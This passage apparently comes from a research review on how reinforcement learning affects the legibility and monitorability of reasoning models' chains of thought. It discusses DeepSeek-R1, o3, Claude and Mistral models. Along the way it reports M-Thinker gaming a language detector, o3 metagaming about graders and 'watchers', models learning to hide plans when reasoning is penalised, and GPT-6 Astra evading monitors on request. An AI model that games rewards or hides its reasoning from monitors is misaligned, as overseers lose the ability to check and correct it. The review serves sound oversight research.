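DeepSeek published the results as curves, without exact values. The vertical axis runs from 0.86 to 1.00, so even at its worst the model probably wrote about six words in seven in the right language. A reader would notice the words in the wrong language, but the text would be far from gibberish.

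It is also unclear which demonstrations the model had learned from. Guo and colleagues write that it used "the same cold start data as DeepSeek-R1", which suggests the few thousand edited traces, but elsewhere in the appendix they write that they made all their distilled models with the later set of 800,000 examples. DeepSeek had filtered mixed languages out of both sets, so the result is evidence against relying on demonstrations either way. The evidence would be stronger if the model had learned from the larger set, because then even about 600,000 filtered reasoning traces were not enough.

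This is still one comparison on one fairly small model. DeepSeek also measured success with the same quantity it rewarded, so the steady curve shows that the model learned to earn the reward, but not that its reasoning became easier to follow.

### Do other models drift after a cold start?

Tina-Open-RS1, the small model whose responses all came to mix languages, had also imitated DeepSeek-R1's traces before reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues measured mixing very differently from DeepSeek, so this result may not be as much worse than DeepSeek's as it sounds. They counted responses with at least one switch. A model that put a single Chinese word in every English answer would be 100% mixed on their measure and almost 100% consistent on DeepSeek's.

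*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that, as reinforcement learning goes on, a model's chain of thought reverts to the language that dominated its original training text. This fits the calculation in the last section, where rewards shift a model towards whichever style is more accurate. Drift in language isn't always bad for legibility. If a model switches from Thai to English, a Thai reader can no longer follow the reasoning, but an English-speaking safety team may find it easier to check.

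*Think Natively* (2025) describes a more extreme example, a model called M-Thinker that was trained to reason in the language of the question, with a cold start followed by reinforcement learning. When the developers removed the language reward, the model answered every question in English, and its accuracy went up. But they kept a reward for reasoning that agreed with the model's English reasoning on the same problem. The easiest way to earn that reward may be to write in English, so the switch can't be attributed entirely to rewards for correct answers.

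Imitation alone seems to keep a model in the language of its demonstrations, and inconsistency seems to begin when imitation training stops. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), a model fine-tuned on Chinese demonstrations used the right language 99.7% of the time, while models trained with rewards were much less consistent.

Sullivan and Koller's theory also implies that no cold start, however large, can guarantee that a model's style stays readable during later training on outcome rewards. Their theorem that outcome rewards allow unlimited drift holds for any starting model, including one that has just had a perfect cold start. Their limit on drift applies only while a model is still training on demonstrations. Their experiments didn't test whether a readable style would last, because no model had both kinds of training.

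### How does the language reward work?

*DeepSeek-R1* defines the language consistency reward as

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

DeepSeek adds this number directly to the other rewards. Take the four attempts from the earlier example again, and suppose that 60% of the words in each mixed attempt are English, the target language:

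| Attempt | Reward for the answer | Language reward | Total | Old advantage | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, correct | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.58 | +1.26 |
| Mixed languages, correct | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | +0.58 | +0.14 |
| Mixed languages, correct | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | +0.58 | +0.14 |
| English, wrong | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.73 | −1.54 |

The correct English attempt is now reinforced much more strongly than the correct mixed ones. But the two English attempts still average −0.14 and the mixed ones +0.14, so training on this group would still favour mixing, about a quarter as strongly as before. It would favour English only if the mixed attempts were less than half English.

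Mixing languages still increases the expected total reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the share of foreign words. That gain must exceed 40 percentage points for a trace with 40% foreign words, but only one point for a trace with 1%. The incentive against mixing is therefore strong for long foreign passages and weak for a few scattered words.

That may help explain why DeepSeek-R1 switched languages in more answers than DeepSeek-R1-Zero in Li and colleagues' test, despite the reward. Only about 0.38% of R1's tokens were in the wrong language, and a model with that share of foreign words would lose less than 0.004 of its reward.

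GRPO closes part of this loophole. When all four attempts at a question are correct, their rewards differ only in the language term. If two are entirely in English and two are 99% English, their advantages are +1 and −1, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, however small it is. The same happens when all four are wrong. So the language reward has the most influence on questions that the model always or never gets right, and less on those in between, where mixing languages could affect the answer.

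### What does the language reward miss?

A count of English words can't detect English words used strangely. Sullivan and Koller give an example of "Claudish", a nickname for the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge, and both versions would earn the full language reward. They also reprint a passage from the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which the evaluation group METR found during its tests. The passage includes the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", and most of it would also earn the full reward.

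The coding model in the earlier example, which came to use "clean" for any code the grader would accept, would also score 1.0. Repetition and missing steps don't affect the reward either, so a model could write the same English sentence a hundred times without lowering its score.

DeepSeek seems to have run into this limit. The second stage of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning rewarded language consistency, but the team still had to lower the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 because higher temperatures produced incoherent text.

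The reward could also remove a useful warning sign. Foreign characters in an English trace are easy to spot, and a developer who sees them can tell that the wording has begun to drift. If the reward suppresses them while the meanings of English words keep shifting, the traces will look more legible than they are. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

Models can also exploit a crude language check. M-Thinker's language reward was all or nothing, based on whether an ordinary language detector accepted the whole response. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that M-Thinker often wrote poor "target-language" reasoning full of English and Chinese. In the printed example, fragments of Thai surround formulas and the English words "up to number less than 2010". According to the paper, the model relied on its stronger languages to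 satisfy a judge of its reasoning and added just enough Thai to pass the detector. DeepSeek's formula would be harder to exploit this way, since every foreign word lowers the score.

### Other ways to hold a style

Of the methods here, only a language reward has been tested in a direct comparison, and it protects only one feature of the style. Developers have three other main options.

**Repeated fine-tuning.** A developer can stop reinforcement learning, filter the model's traces for readability, fine-tune on them and start again. DeepSeek did this once, with 800,000 examples. The second stage of reinforcement learning lasted only 1,700 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so the style had less time to change. Still, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the chain of thought often mixed languages during this stage, particularly when the prompts were in several languages. Fine-tuning can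 apparently reset the style, but further reinforcement learning starts to change it again.

The computing is fairly cheap, at about $10,000 for DeepSeek's data. Less obviously, fine-tuning makes a model's attempts more alike, which leaves less variety for reinforcement learning to select from. *Magistral* describes a smaller model, Magistral Small, whose responses had far lower entropy after a cold start. Mistral loosened the clipping limit to encourage exploration. Lower entropy may also help preserve the style, because the model samples fewer unlikely words, but Mistral didn't check this.

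A KL penalty against a frozen copy of the cold-started model should preserve that model's style better than DeepSeek's moving reference did. In the simple formula given earlier, diverging from the reference doesn't help if the penalty exceeds the reward the model can earn. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the average divergence can't usefully exceed $1/\beta$. With DeepSeek's $\beta$ of 0.001, that limit is 1,000, enough for about 160 of the unlikely Chinese words in the earlier example. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the limit is 10, enough for one or two.

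The penalty can't distinguish a strange phrase from a useful new way to solve a problem, so it discourages both. Guo and colleagues say they kept updating the reference because a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and they wanted to balance stability against room to explore. Mistral dropped the penalty entirely because it found that the model diverged substantially even with it, and that keeping a second copy of the model for reference wasn't worth the computation.

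Direct evidence on legibility is missing. The closest result comes from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which rewarded models for their own certainty rather than for correct answers. This tends to make responses collapse, typically into very short ones. A KL penalty delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Rewarding certainty probably damages text faster than rewarding correct answers does, so this is only a hint that a weak penalty may delay the loss of legibility.

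The most direct way to keep a model's reasoning readable is to reward it for writing text that is easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 with a prover-verifier game, in which a prover model writes solutions to math problems and a weaker verifier model judges whether they are right. The prover sometimes has to argue for a wrong answer, so that the verifier learns to catch misleading solutions. The prover's solutions became easier to check, but it solved only 60% of the grade-school problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. The researchers called this gap the legibility tax.

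Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, found an even larger accuracy gap with a small Llama model, 22.3% against 57.0%. They then split the work between a solver trained only for correctness and a translator that rewrote the solver's solutions so that the verifier could check them. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy was 56.9%, so the tax nearly disappeared.

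Kim and Lee noticed that the translations became shorter and better organised, but they ran no tests with human readers. Their method also does nothing to stop the solver's own reasoning from drifting. Someone who reads only the translation has to trust the translator to report what the solver did, and requiring the same answer is a weak guarantee that it will. However, the loss of accuracy may be smaller for reasoning models. Neither prover could reason privately before writing its solution, and Kim and Lee suspect that this explains some of the loss.

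Developers have another reason to be careful with rewards for readable reasoning. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intentions. DeepSeek mostly avoided grading the reasoning. It graded helpfulness only on the final summary, partly to avoid interfering with the chain of thought, but it graded safety on the reasoning as well.

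### Are demonstrations necessary at all?

Magistral Medium, the larger of Mistral's two models, is a useful test because Mistral trained it without reasoning traces from any other model. A classifier identified the main language of the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and the model earned a bonus if all three matched. The trained model mostly kept to the user's language, and could also reason in languages beyond the six that Mistral added to the training problems.

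So a model can keep to one language without a cold start on reasoning traces. But Mistral started Magistral Medium from a version of Mistral Medium 3 that could already follow instructions, and the prompt told the model to write its thoughts in the user's language, as if working on scratch paper, and to be "as casual and as long as you want". Mistral found the training quite sensitive to this prompt. The earlier fine-tuning and the written instructions may have done much of what DeepSeek's edited traces did for DeepSeek-R1.

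The size of the bonus supports this reading. The bonus was 0.1, while a correct answer added 0.9, so mixing languages would still have increased the expected reward if it had raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 11 percentage points. A classifier that identifies the main language would also tend to miss a few foreign words. If such a weak incentive was enough to prevent mixing, either mixing did little for accuracy or something else was already keeping the model to one language.

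Mistral doesn't report how many responses mixed languages, and describes checking the model's languages by talking to it. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 73.6% in English and ranged from 63.7% (Chinese) to 69.3% (Spanish) in the other languages. Mistral suggests that having to reason in those languages may partly explain the lower scores, though the starting model had a similar gap.

Magistral Small could have provided a better test. Mistral trained three versions of this 24-billion-parameter model: one on Magistral Medium's traces alone, one with reinforcement learning alone, and one on the traces and then with reinforcement learning. All started from the same model, but Mistral compared only their accuracy. Comparing how easily people could follow their reasoning would have given direct evidence of what the demonstrations added.

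### The missing experiment

No study from 2026 seems to have varied the demonstrations and then measured legibility during reinforcement learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) comes close. It fine-tuned models on demonstrations with or without explicit thinking, then trained them with rewards based on scarce, noisy or self-generated signals. Demonstrations with explicit thinking made the later reasoning more faithful and were necessary for substantial learning from scarce data. The study didn't measure whether people or other models could follow the text.

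Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed the chains of thought of two small models through 800 steps of reinforcement learning, with rewards only for accuracy and format. Both models had already had a cold start. The main score multiplies how often a monitor catches the behaviour it is looking for by how often it correctly finds nothing. On average, training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 within the first 300 steps, but it then fell by 0.04. Training on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and instruction-following raised it by 0.15, then by another 0.09.

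Xiong and colleagues link the gains partly to falling entropy, as the models settled on a narrower range of responses. If wording narrows in the same way, early reinforcement learning could strengthen a style that demonstrations have made dominant. That would be more encouraging than the result of DeepSeek's ablation, but the researchers didn't test it. They didn't compare different demonstrations, and a monitor can succeed even when the text is badly written.

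Researchers could test this without a very large model, since DeepSeek's ablation used a model with only 7 billion parameters. They could fine-tune one copy of a base model on edited traces and another on unedited traces from a model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, leave a third copy as it is, and then give all three the same reinforcement learning. People and weaker models could read samples from each copy every few hundred steps. These comparisons would show whether the annotators' style disappears along with the language consistency or lasts longer.

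## Why is some models' reasoning easier to read than others'?

Without that experiment, researchers have mostly based their arguments on finished models, especially OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude models. o3 fills much of its reasoning with odd, repeated words, while Claude models reason in fairly ordinary English. Both companies use outcome-based reinforcement learning, so that method alone can't explain the difference.

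### o3's vocabulary

nostalgebraist gave DeepSeek-R1 and o3 the same question about organic chemistry. R1 worried at length about the name of a compound, in sentences such as "Perhaps I misread the name." o3 began with a recognisable plan for working out the shape of a ring of carbon atoms, but soon wrote "Simpler: Use bridging illusions", "Let's marinade" and "Team musicals overshadow".

Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, measured this vocabulary in a 2025 study of scheming (a model secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). They found that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning as in general web text. At that ratio, a word that appears once in 10 million words on the web would appear about once in 170 words of reasoning.

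1a3orn suspected that the published examples were picked from thousands of more normal ones, but withdrew that suspicion after another reader pointed out the frequencies. The passages that people quote may still be stranger than most. Schoen replies that the study nearly always printed randomly chosen examples next to the selected ones.

It is less clear whether the odd words help the model reason. nostalgebraist gave o3 a string of eight words it often uses in its reasoning and asked it to think about them until it worked out what they meant. The model counted letters, tried ciphers and rearranged initials. Then it wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times and went back to ciphers, without connecting the puzzle to its own writing. Schoen agrees that such loops are probably useless, but thinks that some of the odd words do carry meaning. o3 reads the user's message and writes its reasoning in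 separate channels, so it might be able to use a word in its reasoning that it can't explain when a user asks. This explanation is weaker for nostalgebraist's test, because o3 wrote the loops in the same channel where it was trying to work out what the words meant.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen et al., OpenAI, March 2026) provides better evidence of semantic drift, a gradual change in the words a model uses or what it means by them. Metagaming is reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, beyond what the task's own story includes. The researchers followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. At first it rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used these words more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the story, such as a grader.

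o3 also came to write "Redwood", presumably from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for nearly anything to do with safety or testing. In the five test scenarios that the researchers examined most closely, it used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

1a3orn's shorthand examples came from a single finished model, so they couldn't show a change like this. But o3 also reasoned about graders more often as training went on, so any word that can refer to a grader would do so more often, even if its meaning stayed the same. The choice of "scoreboard" is still a change in wording, and a monitor could easily miss it. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find these words, since they look much more normal than "disclaim" or "illusions".

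### Starting point or direct pressure?

nostalgebraist doubts that current models need strange language to perform well. On this view, rewards for correct answers leave the wording fairly open, and the result depends on details of the training, including how the model writes when reinforcement learning begins. 1a3orn broadly agrees and expects developers to alternate between training on traces and reinforcement learning, which gives them several chances to set the style. 1a3orn also thinks that o3's repetition came from faults in its training, and that a better setup would have produced clearer reasoning and better performance. If they are right, a model that starts from readable traces can stay readable even if nobody rewards it for that.

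Schoen thinks outcome rewards cause semantic drift by default, meaning that models gradually change how they use words unless the developer puts some pressure on the reasoning, for example by making a reward depend on the reasoning's content. Schoen does not claim that models invent a new language or inevitably fall into loops. If the claim is right, a model that starts out readable should become harder to read as training continues without such pressure. Schoen also thinks that easy remedies probably exist, but that nobody knows how they would affect faithfulness.

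Both accounts can explain nearly everything that people have seen in finished models:

| What people have seen | If the starting point decides | If drift is the default |
|---|---|---|
| o3 uses odd words | Something in OpenAI's training sent it in a bad direction | Its wording drifted and OpenAI did too little to stop it |
| DeepSeek-R1 is mostly readable | Its cold start gave it a good style | Its cold start and language reward held back the drift |
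| Claude models are readable | They learned from readable traces | Anthropic's training put pressure on their reasoning |
| Other companies' models are more readable than o3 | They started from a better style | Their developers may have applied pressure without saying so |

nostalgebraist complains that Schoen's view makes no predictions about particular models. If a model's reasoning is unreadable, that counts as drift, and if it is readable, the developer must have done something about it. Schoen makes much the same complaint in return: anyone can blame each unreadable model on its own bug after seeing the result. Both complaints are fair as long as developers keep the details of their training private.

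nostalgebraist and Schoen disagree partly about terms. nostalgebraist would call a cold start like DeepSeek's a good starting point, and Schoen would call it a countermeasure. Their main disagreement is about what happens to the reasoning if the developer then stops training on readable traces and rewards only correct answers. DeepSeek's small experiment with the language reward gives Schoen some support, but the language mixing it found was mild and nothing like "Team musicals overshadow".

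nostalgebraist's best argument concerns the number of other companies. In nostalgebraist's experience, reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and several other families is much closer to ordinary English than o3's, and some of these models are more capable than o3. If o3's style were the default, other developers should have ended up with it just by following a simple recipe and not caring about readability. Schoen replies that outsiders don't know what pressure those developers applied. Many of the published recipes do include a cold start, so these families aren't examples of training without countermeasures. The comparison also relies on one reader's impressions. Jose's scores for 14 models might have replaced them, but a faulty server probably spoiled some of those.

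### What has Anthropic disclosed?

Claude's readable reasoning is weaker evidence for the importance of the starting point because Anthropic put pressure on that reasoning during training. Anthropic (2025) admitted in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4's sabotage risk that training had applied "some optimization pressure" to the reasoning of Opus 4 and its predecessor Sonnet 3.7, which probably discouraged both models from revealing harmful information there. Anthropic had no strict policy against this and discovered its internal miscommunications about it only after METR asked questions. It moved away from the practice with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it was still refraining from training on the chain of thought.

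In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes, mostly near the end of training.

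It is hard to tell from the 8% figure whether, or how much, the error affected style. If the reward code only checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total, its access to the reasoning makes no difference. But in some cases the code included preference models, which score a response by how good it seems. A preference model might give a trace a lower score for mentioning a plan to cheat or for being messy. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

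The same update describes an indirect source of pressure. Early in training, Anthropic fine-tuned Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier Claude models. It had trained those models on transcripts from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Some of the transcripts also went through filters that had access to the reasoning.

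| Claude models | Disclosed pressure on their reasoning |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 | Some direct pressure during training |
| Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | No intended direct pressure, but a style partly inherited from earlier models |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Inherited style, plus accidental exposure to reward code |
| Mythos Preview | Inherited style, partly filtered transcripts, and accidental exposure in about 8% of episodes |

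nostalgebraist saw the 4.5 models as a natural test. If large-scale reinforcement learning always makes reasoning unreadable without direct pressure, Claude models should have become harder to read once Anthropic stopped applying it. nostalgebraist saw no such change and concluded that the inherited traces might have protected the later models. The accidental exposure spoils this argument for Opus 4.6, but not obviously for the 4.5 models.

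Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research whom Schoen quotes in support, doubts that any Claude model has been free of pressure. He guesses that spillover matters at least as much as the practice Anthropic gave up. The same network writes the reasoning and the final answer, so training it to write clear, polite answers could also make its reasoning clearer and more polite. But OpenAI also trained o3 to write readable answers, and o3's reasoning stayed strange. Spillover can explain the difference between Claude and o3 only if it is stronger in Claude, perhaps because Claude models separate reasoning from answers less sharply.

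Given Anthropic's disclosures, Claude can't be treated as a model whose reasoning stayed readable without any training pressure, but the disclosures don't show that pressure made it readable. As far as Anthropic describes it, the early pressure concerned harmful content. A reward that discourages "I'll cheat on this test" could have no effect on unreadable phrases like "vantage illusions parted." To test whether inherited traces or pressure explains the readability, Anthropic would need to train one model on inherited traces with no exposure to reward code, and another with neither the traces nor the exposure, then compare their reasoning.

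People who find a recent Claude model's reasoning easy to follow may also be reading a summary written by another model, not the reasoning itself. *Claude 4*'s system card reported that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need a summary, according to a commenter in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*. Other commenters there point out that the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 no longer mention this, and that Anthropic's documentation describes the output as a summary. Claude's reasoning also tends to be much shorter than o3's, which leaves less room for the wording to deteriorate.

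Anthropic's staff, who can test the original text, replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems just as well. If it had relied on private meanings in its exact wording, the paraphrase should have hurt its performance. This is stronger evidence against private meanings than the impression that the English is readable, but it covers only mathematics.

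### Did safety training make o3 harder to read?

Schoen reports that strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer in o3's reasoning before its safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning directly on reasoning. Schoen had not expected the safety training to affect legibility much.

Schoen's account is first-hand but informal, and it has no before-and-after figures. The metagaming study doesn't say that safety training increased the repetition, but several of its excerpts from late in the earlier reinforcement learning fit Schoen's description. They already contain the odd words. In one, o3 writes that overseers can "inspect vantage of conversation", and in another it discusses passing a test in a conversation that "makes illusions". But most of the sentences make some sense, and the words don't repeat in loops. So o3 seems to have acquired its odd vocabulary during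 reinforcement learning and much of its repetition afterwards. The excerpts are short and have passages cut out, so they can't show how rare the loops were.

If Schoen is right, fine-tuning on reasoning traces made o3's reasoning harder to read, even though DeepSeek used the same basic method to make R1's easier to read. The choice of traces could explain the difference. One guess is that OpenAI used traces written by o3 or a similar model and selected them for safe behaviour. Training on them would then have reinforced any odd words they contained along with the safe behaviour.

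nostalgebraist draws a different lesson. Pressure on o3's reasoning apparently made it less readable, so we shouldn't assume that Anthropic's accidental exposure made Claude more readable. Schoen objects that this confuses imitation of chosen traces with rewards for reasoning that a preference model likes. The distinction is reasonable, but the effect on o3 was a surprise even to someone who had studied the model closely, so confident predictions about Claude seem premature. nostalgebraist also finds the excerpts from before safety training less readable than anything from another company, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If so, safety training can't be the whole explanation for o3.

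OpenAI's later models differ widely in how often non-Latin characters appear in their reasoning. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI published the results in the model's system card. Characters from non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of its reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. That is about 55 tokens in a 10,000-token trace, compared with one or two for the other models.

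Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English. They were also more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, which is a more serious problem. The count doesn't include foreign words in Latin letters or English words with new meanings, so a model could score higher on it while using fewer words like "marinade".

Schoen cites this result as evidence against the idea that OpenAI had a problem with o3 and then fixed it. nostalgebraist says it fits a general tendency for OpenAI's models to pick up odd verbal habits, but admits to explaining it after the fact. The increase is also hard to attribute to traces from o3, because if GPT-5.3-Codex had inherited the habit through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, those models should have shown more of it.

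### How does one generation's style reach the next?

Fine-tuning copies phrases as well as methods, so Anthropic's chain of transcripts could have passed on a readable style even if nobody chose the transcripts for readability.

The same process could pass on bad habits. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models largely on o3's traces, or used such traces to start them off, which would save time. METR's published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain some of o3's odd words, such as "marinade" and "illusions". But the three models may share a base model, which could also explain the resemblance. OpenAI hasn't confirmed either explanation. On 1a3orn's account, the newer models are not independent evidence that reinforcement learning produces strange language, because they may all have learned it from o3.

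An obvious remedy is to filter the old model's traces for legibility before training the new one on them. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, has proposed a specific version of this, and DeepSeek did something similar for R1. This would be difficult for o3 because nearly every trace seems to contain some odd language. In the metagaming study's test scenarios, "Redwood" appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 reasoning tokens. At that rate, a trace of 10,000 tokens would contain it 3.5 times on average. If the occurrences were spread at random, only about 3% of such traces would be free of this one word.

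A developer could remove only the worst traces, but the habit may grow back. Suppose reinforcement learning doubles how often each generation uses an odd word, and the filter removes a third of the occurrences before the next generation learns from the traces. The word then becomes a third more common with each generation, and more than four times as common after five. The filter would have to remove half just to keep the rate steady. Real models won't copy the rate exactly, but a small flaw can add up over generations even when each model looks only slightly worse than the last.

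Rewriting the traces would keep more data than filtering them out, but an editor who turns a strange passage into clear English has to guess what it meant, which is the problem DeepSeek's annotators faced. Neither an editor nor a filter would easily catch "watchers" or "scoreboard", because they look like normal English.

Filtering training transcripts also puts pressure on the chain of thought, and Anthropic lists its filtered transcripts as an exception to its practice of not training against it. A filter that discards hard-to-follow traces mainly selects for style, but one that discards traces in which the model plans something bad may teach the next generation of models to leave such plans unwritten. That would make their reasoning less useful for oversight.

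### What do recent system cards report?

A passage from Claude Sonnet 5's system card, quoted in *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*, reports some increase in illegible thinking compared with other recent models. Most of this thinking isn't completely inscrutable, but it is occasionally so compressed that it is hard to follow. The example given comes from a behavioural test that happened to include a mathematics problem. Anthropic has also described Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of its earlier models.

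These are the first signs that Claude's reasoning may be getting harder to read. Schoen would expect this if Anthropic had fixed the error that exposed reasoning to reward code, because the fix would have eased the pressure keeping it readable. More reinforcement learning or harder tasks could equally explain the change. According to the passage on Sonnet 5, Mythos Preview also wrote highly compressed reasoning at times, and Anthropic trained that model while the error was still present. So that amount of exposure, at least, didn't prevent compressed reasoning.

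OpenAI's recent findings are mainly about monitorability. The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in it compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. This doesn't necessarily mean that Astra's reasoning is harder to read. OpenAI says in a safety overview that Astra could evade its monitors when told to, but that the company has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on verbalised metagaming, the kind of reasoning in which o3's "watchers" appeared.

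Google DeepMind publishes a legibility measure of the kind Davies and Bearman recommend, but outsiders have little to compare it with. Google used to show the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one commenter in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* remembers it as especially structured and legible. The commenter never measured this, and nobody can measure it now from what Google shows users, which is only summaries.

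## What does human-style reasoning cost in capability?

Developers would have a strong reason to give up readable reasoning if it made models much worse at hard problems. DeepSeek suspected from the start that human habits of reasoning might limit a model's performance, and it published benchmark scores for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and for each stage of DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero scores higher on some benchmarks, but other differences in training could explain its lead.

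### DeepSeek's scores at each stage

These are five of the benchmarks in *DeepSeek-R1*, with scores in percent:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after the cold start | R1 after its first reinforcement learning | R1 after fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (a Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
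| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

A few thousand cold-start demonstrations raised DeepSeek-V3-Base's accuracy on AIME by about 43 points, from the 15.6% it scored when R1-Zero's training began. The cold-started model was still 19 points behind R1-Zero, but it had not yet had any reinforcement learning, whereas R1-Zero had been through 10,400 steps. Later training closed the gap. On programming, the cold-started model was already ahead of R1-Zero, even on the problems in LiveCodeBench that Guo and colleagues classed as hard, where it scored 23.2% to R1-Zero's 17.1%.

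DeepSeek blames the small size of the cold-start set for the weak AIME score. Results from the model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples partly support this. That model also started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and had no reinforcement learning of its own, yet it matched R1-Zero on AIME. So on this contest, imitating a large set of filtered traces worked as well as reinforcement learning alone. But the two sets differed in wording as well as size. People and another language model had rewritten the cold-start traces, while the later ones were mostly in the words of a partly trained R1.

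R1-Zero beat the final R1 by 4.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 9.3 points on CNMO, which is better evidence that human-style reasoning reduces capability. But several differences besides style could explain these gaps. R1's first round of reinforcement learning never had the doubled token limit that raised R1-Zero's accuracy late in training, so R1-Zero got more practice at very long attempts, which may matter most on olympiad problems. R1 also learned from rewards for helpfulness, safety and consistent language, and about a quarter of its 800,000 examples did not involve reasoning.

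The same problem affects R1's advantages. R1 follows instructions far better than R1-Zero, but DeepSeek trained R1 to do that and gave R1-Zero no such training, so the gain isn't evidence that readable reasoning helps.

Language may partly explain the CNMO gap, though this is only a guess. If DeepSeek posed the problems in Chinese, R1's demonstrations and language reward would have pushed it to reason in Chinese, while R1-Zero could use English whenever that worked better.

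R1-Zero's scores also vary between publications. A table in *Magistral* cites DeepSeek but gives R1-Zero 71.0% on AIME and 73.3% on GPQA, presumably from an earlier version of DeepSeek's paper. With those figures, R1 leads by nearly nine points on AIME instead of two, and R1-Zero's lead on GPQA shrinks to less than two points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a two-point difference on it is about half a problem.

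To measure how much capability a model loses when its reasoning is made legible, DeepSeek would have to run the same reinforcement learning twice, starting from demonstrations that differed only in wording. The closest it came was its test of the language reward, which slightly lowered coding scores.

### What happens when a model can't switch languages?

Researchers can also prevent a trained model from using a habit and see whether it performs worse. Li and colleagues did this with language switching in QwQ-32B-Preview by removing one language's tokens from the possible next tokens at every step. When they gave the model Chinese prompts and allowed it to write only in Chinese, its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points. A drop that large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0017).

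Li and colleagues then tried fill-in-the-blank problems from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, and got the opposite result: the model did better when it could write only in Chinese. They think it was stronger in Chinese on these problems, because its training text would have contained them mostly in Chinese, but still switched to English out of habit. If so, mixing languages has no general advantage. It helps or hurts depending on whether the model switches to or away from the language it handles better for that problem.

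Blocking tokens also disrupts the model's generation, which could account for some of the loss on MATH500. For example, the model may be about to write "undefined" in a Chinese sentence. The English word is one token, while the two obvious Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. With the English token blocked, the model has to continue with a less likely token, and it hasn't been trained to recover from this. A model that had learned to reason only in Chinese might do much better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the hard restriction may itself lower accuracy. They could estimate this effect by blocking equally common Chinese words instead and measuring how much accuracy fell.

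In their other experiment, they tried to keep only the useful switches. They trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity whether a switch would help, hurt or make no difference, then used it to block some switches and force others. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 on the Gaokao problems, averaged over five ways of splitting the data. The gains varied a lot between splits, with standard deviations of 1.01 and 2.12 points. On AIME 2024, the best version solved one more problem, a gain of 3.33 points.

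All of this concerns Chinese prompts. The model almost never switched languages on English prompts, so a ban on switching could hardly have reduced its capability there.

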